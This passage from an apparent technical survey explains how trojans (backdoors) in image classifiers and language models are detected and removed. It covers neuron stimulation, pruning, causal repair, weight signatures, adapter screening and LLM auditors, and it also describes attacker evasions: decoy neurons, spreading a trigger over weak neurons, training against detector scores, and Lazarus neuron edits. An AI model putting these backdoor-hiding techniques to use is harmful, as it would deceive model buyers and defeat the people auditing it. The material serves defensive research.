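| h2 | 0.21 and 1.11 | 0.21 and 1.11 |
| h3 | 0.31 and 1.12 | 5.7 and 1.12 |

Forcing h3 changes the answer only in the trojaned network, but forcing h1 changes it in both networks because h1 is the neuron that recognises class A. A detector that relied only on forcing would therefore flag the clean network too.

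### Artificial Brain Stimulation

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the method of Liu, Lee and colleagues, is named after the medical practice of stimulating neurons with an electric current. It needs at least one clean image per label and has three stages.

In the first stage, ABS runs an image through the network and picks a neuron. It varies that neuron's activation, v, holds the rest of its layer at the recorded values and recomputes the later layers. This gives a curve for each label. For h3 in the trojaned toy network, the curves on the class B image are A = 0.2 + 5v and B = 1.01 + 0.1v.

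In a deeper ReLU network, each curve consists of many straight pieces and can have a narrow peak. For example, the target label's output might rise only when the neuron's activation is near 70, while ordinary images keep it near 20. With N neurons in each of k layers, a curve can have on the order of Nᵏ pieces, and calculating the curves exactly took hours on a large network. ABS therefore samples the curves and adds points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line. It also staggers the sampling points of different labels, so a peak that falls between the points on one curve may still show up as a bend in another.

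The second stage ranks the neurons. For each label, ABS measures how far a neuron can raise that label's output on images of other classes, and keeps the smallest rise. A trigger should work on every image, so a neuron that raises the output on only some of them is less likely to be compromised. ABS then subtracts the second-highest label's rise from the highest, because a neuron that detects a feature shared by several classes raises several labels at once. With activations up to 1.1, h3 raises A by 5.5 and B by 0.11, for a score of 5.39. The ordinary neurons h1 and h2 each score 0.99. They would rank highest in the clean network, so a high rank alone does not show that a neuron is compromised.

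In the third stage, ABS takes the top ten candidates and searches for a trigger that activates each one. It adjusts a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, to minimise

```
w₁·(change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂·(candidate's activation) + w₃·(size of the mask)
```

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each goal. ABS uses 30% of the clean images for this search and stamps the resulting pattern on the rest. If the pattern sends nearly all of them to one label, the network is probably trojaned. For filters, ABS searches for a simple transformation of each pixel and its surroundings instead of a patch.

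Lighting the toy network's corner pixel raises h3 to 1.1 and changes h1 and h2 by only 0.1 each, so A wins easily. Raising h1 to 1.1 on the same class B image requires raising x1 to 1, which also raises h2 to 1.1 and leaves A and B tied at 1.21. A can win only if the search also darkens x2, which produces an ordinary image of class A. Liu, Lee and colleagues call this entanglement "confounding". In a trojaned digit classifier, they found an ordinary neuron and a compromised one with similar curves. No input raised the ordinary neuron above 1.8, which was too low to have any effect, while the trigger raised the compromised one to 10.4.

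Searching for a trigger can also reveal a Trojan that forcing cannot. In the version of the toy Trojan where the attacker raised the weight from t to h1, forcing h1 bypasses its incoming weights, so the clean and trojaned networks give identical curves. The networks differ only when an actual input lights the corner, which takes h1 to 3.1 in the trojaned network and 0.2 in the clean one.

### Results on 321 networks

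Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets, using one image per label. A network's score is the share of held-back images it assigned to a single label when the best reconstructed trigger was applied.

| Task | Highest score, clean networks | Lowest score for any trigger, trojaned networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80% | 90% |
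| German road signs | 65% | 93% |
| ImageNet photographs | 20% | 90% |
| Faces | 10% | 100% |
| Age | 38% | 100% |
| US road signs | 5% | 77% |

The paper reports a detection rate of over 90% in most cases and 100% in many, but these figures are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of trojaned networks that ABS flagged at a fixed threshold. A threshold of 85% would separate trojaned from clean networks for five of the tasks but miss the US sign classifier with the bomb trigger, which scored 77%, high only in comparison with the clean network's 5%. To decide whether a network is trojaned, the researchers propose comparing the suspect neuron's score with the scores of 100 random neurons in the same network. The highest clean scores came from patterns that resembled deer antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have (see "Natural Trojans, false alarms and what a positive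 result means").

The inspector also has to guess how large the trigger might be. In the main tests, the mask could cover up to 6% of the image, about the size of most of the triggers. When the real trigger covered 25%, the pattern found under this limit worked on only 40% of images. Raising the limit to 25% increased the success rate to 100%. A scan took from about two minutes for a small network to five hours for a face-recognition network with 2,622 labels.

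Liu, Lee and colleagues then scanned 30 networks from a public collection, 15 that estimate age and 15 that classify gender. One reconstructed pattern made an age classifier assign 88% of test images to the 25–32 group. The other age classifiers scored between 11% and 57%, and the researchers called this outlier "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". One gender classifier scored 86%, but others reached 83%. High scores mean less with only two labels, since many images belong to the chosen label anyway. Nobody knew whether any of the 30 networks had a Trojan, so the researchers could not confirm that the suspicious age classifier did.

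### When one neuron is not enough

ABS assumes that a single neuron can raise the target's output. This was true of every trojaned network in the main tests. The average number of compromised neurons per network ranged from two to eight, depending on the task and architecture. A trigger reconstructed from any one of these neurons worked.

An attacker can try to avoid this by replacing h3 with fifty weak copies, the same change that hid the toy Trojan from slicing. Forcing one copy to 1.1 on the class B image raises A's score from 0.2 to 0.31, far below B's 1.01. The inspector has to force eight copies at once before A scores higher than B. Each copy scores only 0.11 in the ranking, below the ordinary neurons h1 and h2. In a real layer, hundreds of ordinary neurons might rank above the copies and fill the list of candidates.

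Testing groups of neurons soon becomes impractical. A layer of n neurons has n!/(k!(n − k)!) groups of size k, and trying s activation levels for each neuron multiplies this by sᵏ. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and ten levels, the numbers are

| Neurons forced together | Groups | Tests per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 50 million |
| 3 | 166 million | 166 billion |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

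An inspector would need some way to guess which neurons work together, and Liu, Lee and colleagues leave that problem open.

The researchers tested three attackers who knew about ABS. One trained the Trojan while keeping the activations within a layer similar to each other. The other two kept activations on triggered images close to those on clean images, one on average and the other at the point of greatest difference. ABS still detected every Trojan, but the researchers had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of ten. Accuracy on clean images generally fell as the attackers tried harder to spread the Trojan, and the researchers stopped once it had dropped by more than three percentage points. An attacker who sets the weights by hand, as with the fifty copies, might avoid this loss.

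### When the trigger works only on some inputs

ABS also assumes that the trigger works on any input. If a trigger affects only stop signs, forcing the responsible neuron's activation to a different value may do little on images of other signs. ABS scores each neuron by the smallest rise in the target label's output across all its images, so one unaffected image can keep the right neuron off the list of candidates.

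To test this, Liu, Lee and colleagues planted ten Trojans in one photograph classifier, each of which made it label images of one class as the next class. They gave ABS five extra images per class, and it found nine of the ten Trojans. But a pattern resembling antlers also made clean networks label every tested image of one class as "deer". A pattern that has to work on only one class is easier to find by accident, so relaxing the assumption brings more false alarms.

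### Removing dormant neurons

A dormant neuron stays nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so a user may be able to remove it without knowing what it does. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used this in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) to disable Trojans without looking for a trigger or a target. They ran clean images through a network, recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by 4%.

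In the toy network, h3 has an average activation of zero, so it is pruned first. The network then scores the triggered image (0, 1, 1) 0.31 for A and 1.12 for B, which classifies it correctly. Removing h3 from the clean network would also do no harm, so pruning can repair a network without revealing whether it had a Trojan.

Pruning had three phases in real networks. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered images. The next group responded only to the trigger, so removing them lowered the attack success rate while accuracy held. After that, accuracy began to fall too. The Trojans stopped working once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, but a user without the trigger can't tell when that happens. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% for a road-sign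 detector.

An attacker who expects pruning can put the Trojan in neurons that the network needs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did this by pruning a clean network, training the remaining neurons on poisoned data and then restoring the removed neurons as decoys. The decoys' biases are low enough to keep them dormant, so the user's pruning removes them first. In the speech recogniser, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 55%.

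Fine-pruning prunes the network and then retrains it briefly on clean data. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which retraining would barely change. Retraining can then alter neurons that are active on both triggered and clean inputs.

| Network and attack | Attack success, no defence | After retraining alone | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
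|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the user needs enough clean data to retrain the network. The road-sign Trojan was harder to remove partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Liu, Lee and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' finding that pruning without retraining quickly reduced accuracy on normal data.

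### Scoring neurons by their effect

Once an inspector has a suspected target and a working trigger, it makes sense to repair only the responsible neurons. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, developed a tool called CARE for this. It gives each neuron the score

```
E[ y | do(h = v) ]
```

This is the average of the target's output y over a sample of inputs when the tool forces neuron h to the value v. The word "do" means that the tool intervenes to set h to v, rather than picking inputs on which h happens to equal v. When the neurons of the trojaned toy network are forced to 1.1 one at a time, the average A score over the two ordinary images is 6.1 for h3, 1.2 for h1 and 0.7 for h2.

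CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and searches for small changes to their weights that stop the trigger from working and preserve accuracy. In three image classifiers, it reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to under 1%. Accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points in one and 0.4 in another, and rose by 0.6 in the third. The researchers measured attack success with triggers that CARE had reconstructed using the Neural Cleanse method. The attacker's own trigger can look different, so the results do not show that it stopped working.

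The causal scores helped to find the right neurons. On average, the repair reduced attack success by 99.5% when neurons were selected with CARE, by less than 30% when they were selected by gradient, and by 6% when they were selected at random. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at a neuron's current value, so it can miss an effect that begins only at a much higher activation. Adjusting every weight in the network for the same length of time reduced attack success by 36%, because the search had too many weights to adjust.

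*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) combines scoring and forcing in a detector that needs neither a trigger nor a known target. For each possible target, the detector runs clean images of various classes through the network and calculates how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to that target's score, even though the network chose another class. These contributions are called counterfactual attributions. The detector then forces the highest-ranked neurons to a high activation, a few at a time, and records the network's accuracy. In a trojaned network, accuracy should collapse after only a few neurons are forced, because those few carry the trigger's signal.

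This ranking assumes the neurons behind the Trojan also respond to some clean images, whereas pruning assumes they are dormant on clean images. The toy network's h3 contributes nothing on them, so counterfactual attribution would rank it low while pruning would remove it at once. Sikka and colleagues did find neurons in trojaned networks that responded to both the trigger and ordinary features.

The detector leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, but it must be trained on hundreds of networks labelled clean or trojaned to recognise a suspicious accuracy curve. Its best ROC-AUC was 0.96 on simple digit classifiers, 0.90 on TrojAI's first round, 0.76 on the second and 0.72 on the third. The later rounds had more architectures and included filter triggers. Detection also depended heavily on how many classes the trigger affected. In the second round, ROC-AUC was 0.95 for Trojans that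 worked on all classes, 0.63 for those that worked on two, and 0.55, close to chance, for those that worked on one.

### Interventions in language models

Researchers use two main interventions to study language models, ablation and patching. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines ablation as setting a component's activation to zero or an average, and patching as replacing it with the activation from a different input. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

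The units tested are often larger than neurons. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) examined whole modules and found that MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer, mattered most for the Trojan. Later work looks at attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made individual heads attend equally to all earlier tokens, which reduced attack success by 38% to 60% in the most important layers. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues that scores each head by the effect of ablating it. It then uses the most important heads to calculate a vector that strengthens or weakens the Trojan when added to the model's activations.

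These studies start with a known trigger, so they explain Trojans rather than detect them. They also show that a unit's activity alone can be misleading. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a harmless planted Trojan that makes them continue English text in French or German after a three-word phrase. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each a fixed pattern across many neurons. In an 8-billion-parameter model, some features perfectly distinguished triggered prompts from other text.

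Many of these features had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Ablating features in the attention and MLP outputs rarely stopped the switch of language. The features that did affect it were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Ablating a set of them reduced French answers to triggered prompts by up to 79 percentage points, and in other runs, adding a single feature made the model continue 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. A second type of autoencoder also found features that detected the trigger perfectly, but ablating them reduced French answers by at most 6 points.

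Even a successful intervention may not show where the Trojan is stored. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that a component can be important during a run even if its own weights don't hold the ability, since it may depend on computation in earlier layers.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* is closest to ABS, since it works with single neurons and doesn't need the real trigger. Its method searches for a string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then selects neurons whose activations that string raises sharply or changes in sign. It reduces the weights of these neurons, which make up about 0.1% of the total. In six models, this cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept about 97% of normal performance. The method selects neurons by their activity, which Antoun and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how much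 control they have, but the fall in attack success is causal evidence that at least some of them mattered. The search applies only to Trojans that unlock harmful answers, and it could find an ordinary jailbreak instead of the planted trigger.

Some Trojans may have no small set of neurons to remove. Hughes and colleagues pruned attention heads and MLP layers in their trojaned models. Pruning weakened Trojans that suppressed refusals faster than it weakened the models' general ability, but this was not true of Trojans that made a model write negatively about a subject. Removing half of the components reduced the negative-writing Trojan's success from 46% to about 26%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Testing heads one at a time can also fail because other heads compensate. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025),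 a study unrelated to Trojans, found that patching a single head often had little effect for this reason.

A direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, may be a better unit to test than a single neuron. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a single direction could represent a Trojan in a language model. This direction overlapped with the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so deleting it outright made the model less safe. The researchers instead edited the weights layer by layer to remove the Trojan's direction while preserving the part involved in refusal. Across six attacks and two model families, this lowered the attack success rate more than the other defences they tried, with little loss of ability or safety. The method needs information about the trigger, so somebody has to find the Trojan first.

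## Weight signatures: looking for a Trojan without running the network

Weight analysis assumes that planting a Trojan changes some weights in a way that training on clean data does not. An inspector who knows what change to look for can search for it without running the network, guessing the trigger or knowing the target. In principle, this works equally well whether the trigger is an image patch or a topic of conversation. The assumption fails for some cryptographic constructions, whose weights provably reveal nothing about the Trojan (see "Undetectable Trojans: what has been proved"), but most attackers plant Trojans by ordinary training on poisoned data.

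The trojaned toy network has such a mark. Its weights into A are 1, 0.1 and 5, which average 2.03, and its weights into B are 0.1, 1 and 0.1, which average 0.40. In the clean version, both averages are 0.40.

### The average weight of each class

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explained why poisoned training data should leave this mark in an image classifier. One step of gradient descent on one training image changes the final-layer weights into class i by

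```
change = η·(yᵢ − pᵢ)·z
```

Here z holds the activations of the last hidden layer, η is the step size and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives class i. The value yᵢ is 1 if the image is labeled i and 0 otherwise. ReLU activations are never negative, so each image raises the weights into its labeled class and lowers the weights into the others. With clean training data, only images of class i raise the weights into class i. In a poisoned training set, images from every class carry the target label, so the features of all the other classes also raise the weights into the target class.

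In the clean toy network, one training step on the triggered image (0, 1, 1), falsely labelled A, raises w by 0.76 and the other two weights into A by 0.14 and 0.76. The average weight into A rises from 0.40 to 0.95, while the average weight into B falls from 0.40 to −0.15.

To decide whether the highest average is suspicious, Fields and colleagues used a standard test for a single outlier. It divides the gap between the two highest averages by the whole range:

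```
Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)
```

Suppose a network has eight classes, with average weights of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.06. Then Q = 0.05/0.09 = 0.56. For eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the last class is probably a Trojan's target. The test is useless for the toy network because it has only two classes, so the gap equals the range and Q is always 1.

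The researchers applied the test to 676 networks from TrojAI, 174 of them trojaned. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 detected 98% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Filter triggers were harder to detect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of Trojans missed when 9% of clean networks are flagged, with 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table. Networks with more poisoned training data tended to have a higher Q, so Trojans planted with less of it are harder to detect.

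Fields and colleagues then examined networks trojaned by the inventors of the attack on finished networks. That attack retrains only part of a network, but the target still stood out clearly in the face and speech recognisers. It did not stand out in the age classifier, because the attack had raised the target's average from an unusually low starting point to a level that looked normal. An inspector with the original network would have seen the rise.

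An attacker can also train the Trojan to evade this test. When the researchers did so on German road signs, the target class's average weight no longer stood out. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, attack success fell from 99.1% to 98.3%, and the target's weights formed an odd pattern that was easy to see in a plot. To use these clues, a buyer would need to know what accuracy to expect or what pattern to look for.

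### Classifiers trained on many networks

Instead of choosing one statistic in advance, an inspector can collect many networks labelled clean or trojaned and train a classifier to tell them apart. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

```
score = c₁·w₁ + c₂·w₂ + … + cₙ·wₙ + b
```

This is difficult because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. If someone swaps h1 and h3 in the toy network, along with all their connections, the network computes the same outputs. But the weights into A, listed in order, change from (1, 0.1, 5) to (5, 0.1, 1). A classifier that had learned to detect a large third weight would now miss the Trojan. A layer of 1,024 neurons has more than 10²⁶³⁹ possible orders. Two training runs without a Trojan can produce different orders, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons without changing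 the network's outputs.

Sorting the weights removes the difficulty, since both lists become (0.1, 1, 5). Another solution is to use only quantities that don't depend on the order. Reese and colleagues describe how one TrojAI team derived such quantities. A general formula for three numbers, with terms up to the second power, has 13 coefficients. If reordering the numbers must leave the result unchanged, only four remain:

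```
score = a + b·(sum) + c·(sum of squares) + d·(sum)²
```

The same four are enough for any number of weights. The weights into A sum to 1.2 in the clean toy network and 6.1 in the trojaned one, and their squares sum to 1.02 and 26.01, respectively. A whole weight matrix needs more complicated formulas because its rows and columns can each be reordered.

Subtracting the weights of a common starting model can also help detect Trojans. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) cites work by Huster and colleagues (2024), who subtracted a reference model's weights and gave the differences to a linear classifier. This worked well on several Trojan-detection benchmarks. Networks trained from the same starting model usually keep its order of neurons, so a classifier can compare their weights position by position.

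Another TrojAI team summarised the weights in more detail. Its method has three steps:

1. Arrange the weights of each layer, or of each channel within a layer, as a matrix.
2. Calculate statistics for each matrix. These include the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread and skew of the weights, several measures of the matrix's overall size, and its singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns.
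3. Give the statistics to a classifier trained on labelled networks, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The team tried this on seven TrojAI rounds. The times are for all the networks in a round.

| Round | Task | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
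| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Most of these results are very good, and the method is much faster than trigger inversion. In round 18, however, its cross-entropy was worse than 0.69, the score a detector would get by giving every network a 50% chance of being trojaned. The method still ranked the networks better than chance, but it scored badly because it was confidently wrong about some of them, and its probabilities would have misled a buyer who took them at face value.

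### Why the signal weakens in large networks

In an experiment that used the same data and type of trigger for every network, detection became less accurate as the networks grew. According to Reese and colleagues, this is because a small network needs a few big changes to override its normal answer, while a large one can combine many slight changes, none of which is unusual by itself.

In the toy Trojan with fifty weak copies of h3, the largest weight into A is 1, the same as in the clean network, so a detector that looks at the largest weight finds nothing. The weights into A still add up to 6.1, compared with 1.2 for B, so the averages would reveal this Trojan. But in a network with millions of weights, the inspector does not know which ones to add together.

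A large network also yields more statistics, and a classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which of them matter. Large networks take more compute to train, so there are usually fewer examples. The comparison also mixed different architectures, and Trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others. The trend is therefore plausible, but the experiment does not isolate its cause.

### Screening adapters

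With language models, the weight change is often available separately. A LoRA adapter, a common type, contains a low-rank update, which is a compact description of what to add to some of the model's weight matrices. An inspector who downloads the adapter already has the difference between the original and altered models.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a Trojan adds one simple link, from a trigger to a response, so a single pattern should dominate the adapter's update to the weights. The update's singular values measure the strength of each pattern. Suppose one adapter's update has singular values of 4, 3 and 3, and another's has 8, 1 and 1. The largest pattern supplies 40% of the total in the first and 80% in the second. Entropy, which is high when the patterns have similar strengths, is 1.09 in the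 first and 0.64 in the second.

The detector calculates five statistics for an adapter's update to each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. The statistics are the largest singular value, its share of the total, the update's overall size, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, then uses these numbers to classify the adapter as trojaned or clean.

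The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters each time. Every detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters in its test. Because each test included only 50 clean adapters, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%, or up to 600 for every 10,000 clean adapters that a public platform screened.

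The mark also differed between model families. Kurtosis was the most informative statistic for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the largest value's share for Qwen, so an inspector needs labelled adapters for each family. Detection may also depend on model size. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites another adapter detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

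### Reading the trigger from the weights

The tests so far indicate whether a network has a Trojan or identify a suspected target, but they don't recover the trigger. Khilar's method recovers part of the trigger by comparing a fine-tuned language model with the model it started from. Training a model to respond to a token must change the weights that process that token. The method therefore measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

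For example, in the variant of the toy Trojan where the attacker raised the weight connecting t to h1 from 0.1 to 3, only that weight differs from the clean network. If the inspector sets each input to 1 by itself and applies the weight differences, x1 and x2 give 0 and t gives 2.9, so t is the trigger.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it acts more strongly on some tokens than on others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model, the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score σ with its average μ and standard deviation s over a few clean fine-tunes:

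```
z = (σ − μ) / s
```

This step is essential. In one comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with the step and in none of them without it. The inspector also has to know how a token is represented when it reaches each layer, and measures this by running the original model, without ever running the suspect model.

Khilar planted Trojans that made small models agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the training data also included decoys, which were similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" paired with honest answers. The method returns a single token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. For this trigger it returned "ledger", and for all 14 ordinary Trojans in the main test it returned a token from the true trigger.

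The test examines only the early layers. It found the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose attacker had avoided some of those layers, but in none of the 16 whose attacker had avoided all of them and disguised the gap. Another attacker trained the Trojan against the test's score, and the test then failed on both trigger designs tried, with no loss of attack success or accuracy. In those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but another token scored higher overall. Reporting the top token from each part would have found the trigger, though Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce for clean models.

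A high score is a clue about what the model was trained on, but the inspector may not have found the weights that make the Trojan work. Removing the mark does not repair the model. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method returned the Trojan's trigger even though the Trojan had stopped working.

### Language models as auditors

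A weight change can look suspicious even when the buyer asked for it. For example, a company might pay a supplier to make a coding model use a new internal web address. Bulut's study gave a language model, GPT-6 Astra, both the evidence from the weights and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

GPT-6 Astra read a one-page summary with 80 rows, not the raw weights. A script made the summary by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and working out which tokens the change favoured. The main Trojan made a small coding model (270 million parameters) send web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". In one summary, the row that pointed to the Trojan showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model would normally write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

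GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When the description allowed the new address, it flagged one of the 47. Its verdicts also depended on the rows that showed the change. It flagged none of the trojaned models when Bulut removed those rows, but removing the same number of other rows made almost no difference.

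Most of the success came from the summary. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though with 26 false alarms instead of 7. The results also depended on the kind of Trojan. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new address, 6 of 15 that sent an additional request, and none of the 12 that changed one character of the address.

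The detector based on a summary of the weights flagged none of the 48 trojaned adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the half of the summary that describes a different part of the model was empty. This is a weakness of the summary, and the adapters' weights may still contain evidence of the Trojans. The spectral test examines the attention matrices, but it was not tried on these adapters.

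Running the models worked better. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list instead of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 trojaned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. An inspector who can safely run the suspect model has little reason to rely on this weight summary alone.

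### Lazarus

An attacker who edits weights directly, without training, leaves a different kind of signature. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a method called Lazarus that inserts a trojan into a language-model agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. It modifies neurons that are dormant on ordinary inputs so that they respond to a trigger by producing the attacker's command. The edited models kept most of their performance on standard benchmarks, so a buyer would be unlikely to notice the change by testing.

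The researchers then tried to find the edits without the original model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints, made from three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. Their detector examines the neurons in one layer and combines five measurements. Two show whether the size of a neuron's weights is unusual for its layer. The other three detect patterns that the researchers knew their own method would create.

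After training on 151 of the checkpoints, the detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The two general measurements alone also caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints but flagged 32.3% of the clean ones, so the low false positive rate depended on knowing how Lazarus works.

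Zeng and colleagues also asked two language models to audit each checkpoint. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no original to compare it with.

| Auditor | Edited: flagged | Edited: called clean | Clean: flagged | Clean: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision or the audit failed. GPT-6 Astra almost never flagged a clean model, but it also never cleared one. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones. The summary of Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) calls the threat "detectable by frontier agents". That is true of many edits, but neither auditor's verdicts would be enough to approve a model for use.

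A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines evidence from the weights with tests that run the model. It can also work without the original model, and it had similar trouble clearing models. It labelled four of five trojaned models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

### With and without the original model

In the toy network, subtracting the clean version leaves one non-zero difference, 4.9 for w. Real fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights it is allowed to change, but only slightly. In Khilar's models, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the scanned layers by about 0.1% of their overall size. Without the original to subtract, an inspector would have to spot something odd in a change about a thousand times smaller than the weights it is mixed with.

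Lazarus doesn't need the original because its edits are concentrated in a few neurons. These neurons change a lot, so they can look unusual beside the thousands of others in the same layer. Fields and colleagues likewise compare each class with the other classes in the same network.

A clean model made the same way as the suspect, which buyers seldom have, is even more useful than the original because it also shows what ordinary fine-tuning does. In an earlier experiment by Bulut, a language model examined the weights with its own analysis code. Given one trojaned and one clean fine-tune, it picked the trojaned one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only two of the 17 trojaned models. It often detected the changed output but did not label it a Trojan without finding a trigger.

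Subtraction can also miss a Trojan that was already in the original model, for example from an attack on its pretraining data, because the Trojan is present in both models and mostly cancels out. The buyer also has to obtain the true original, and a dishonest supplier could lie about which model that is.

### Who made the Trojans

A detector can look accurate because its developers tested it on Trojans they had planted themselves, with the mark they expected. The studies differ in how well they guard against this.

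| Study | What the inspector needs besides the suspect | Who made the test Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and colleagues | Nothing | Mostly TrojAI's testers and the inventors of another attack |
| Reese and colleagues | Many labelled networks | TrojAI's testers |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 500 labelled adapters | The detector's authors |
| Khilar | The original and a few clean fine-tunes | The detector's author |
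| Bulut | The original and dozens of clean fine-tunes | The detector's author, with some ideas from a language model |
| Zeng and colleagues | 151 labelled checkpoints | The detector's authors |

Fields and colleagues have the most independent evidence, since other people built most of their networks and their test doesn't require training a classifier. They chose the threshold of 0.38 after seeing the scores, but the exact value mattered little. A threshold of 0.433 would have missed 4.5% of the networks with polygon triggers and flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. In TrojAI, the testers made the Trojans, but the teams trained their classifiers on networks that the testers had produced in the same way as the test networks. A classifier can then learn patterns specific to that process (see "How detectors perform on models their authors have not seen").

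The perfect score on adapters is the hardest to interpret because the same two triggers, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", appeared in both the training and the test adapters. The detector may have learned to recognise Trojans in general, or only these two attacks. The Lazarus detector has the same problem, because its training and test checkpoints came from one editing method and the same three base models.

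Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating the triggers for the main test, but chose which layers to scan after experiments with the triggers of six of the 14 models, so only the other eight tested the whole method on new triggers. The triggers quoted in the paper were all short phrases ending in a colon, planted through the same task in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Bulut fixed the whole method before building the test models, then asked a different language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to invent new hidden behaviours without telling it how the detector worked. GPT-6 Astra flagged two of the 16 models that learned one of the harmful behaviours.

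## Activation patterns: comparing the network's internal activity
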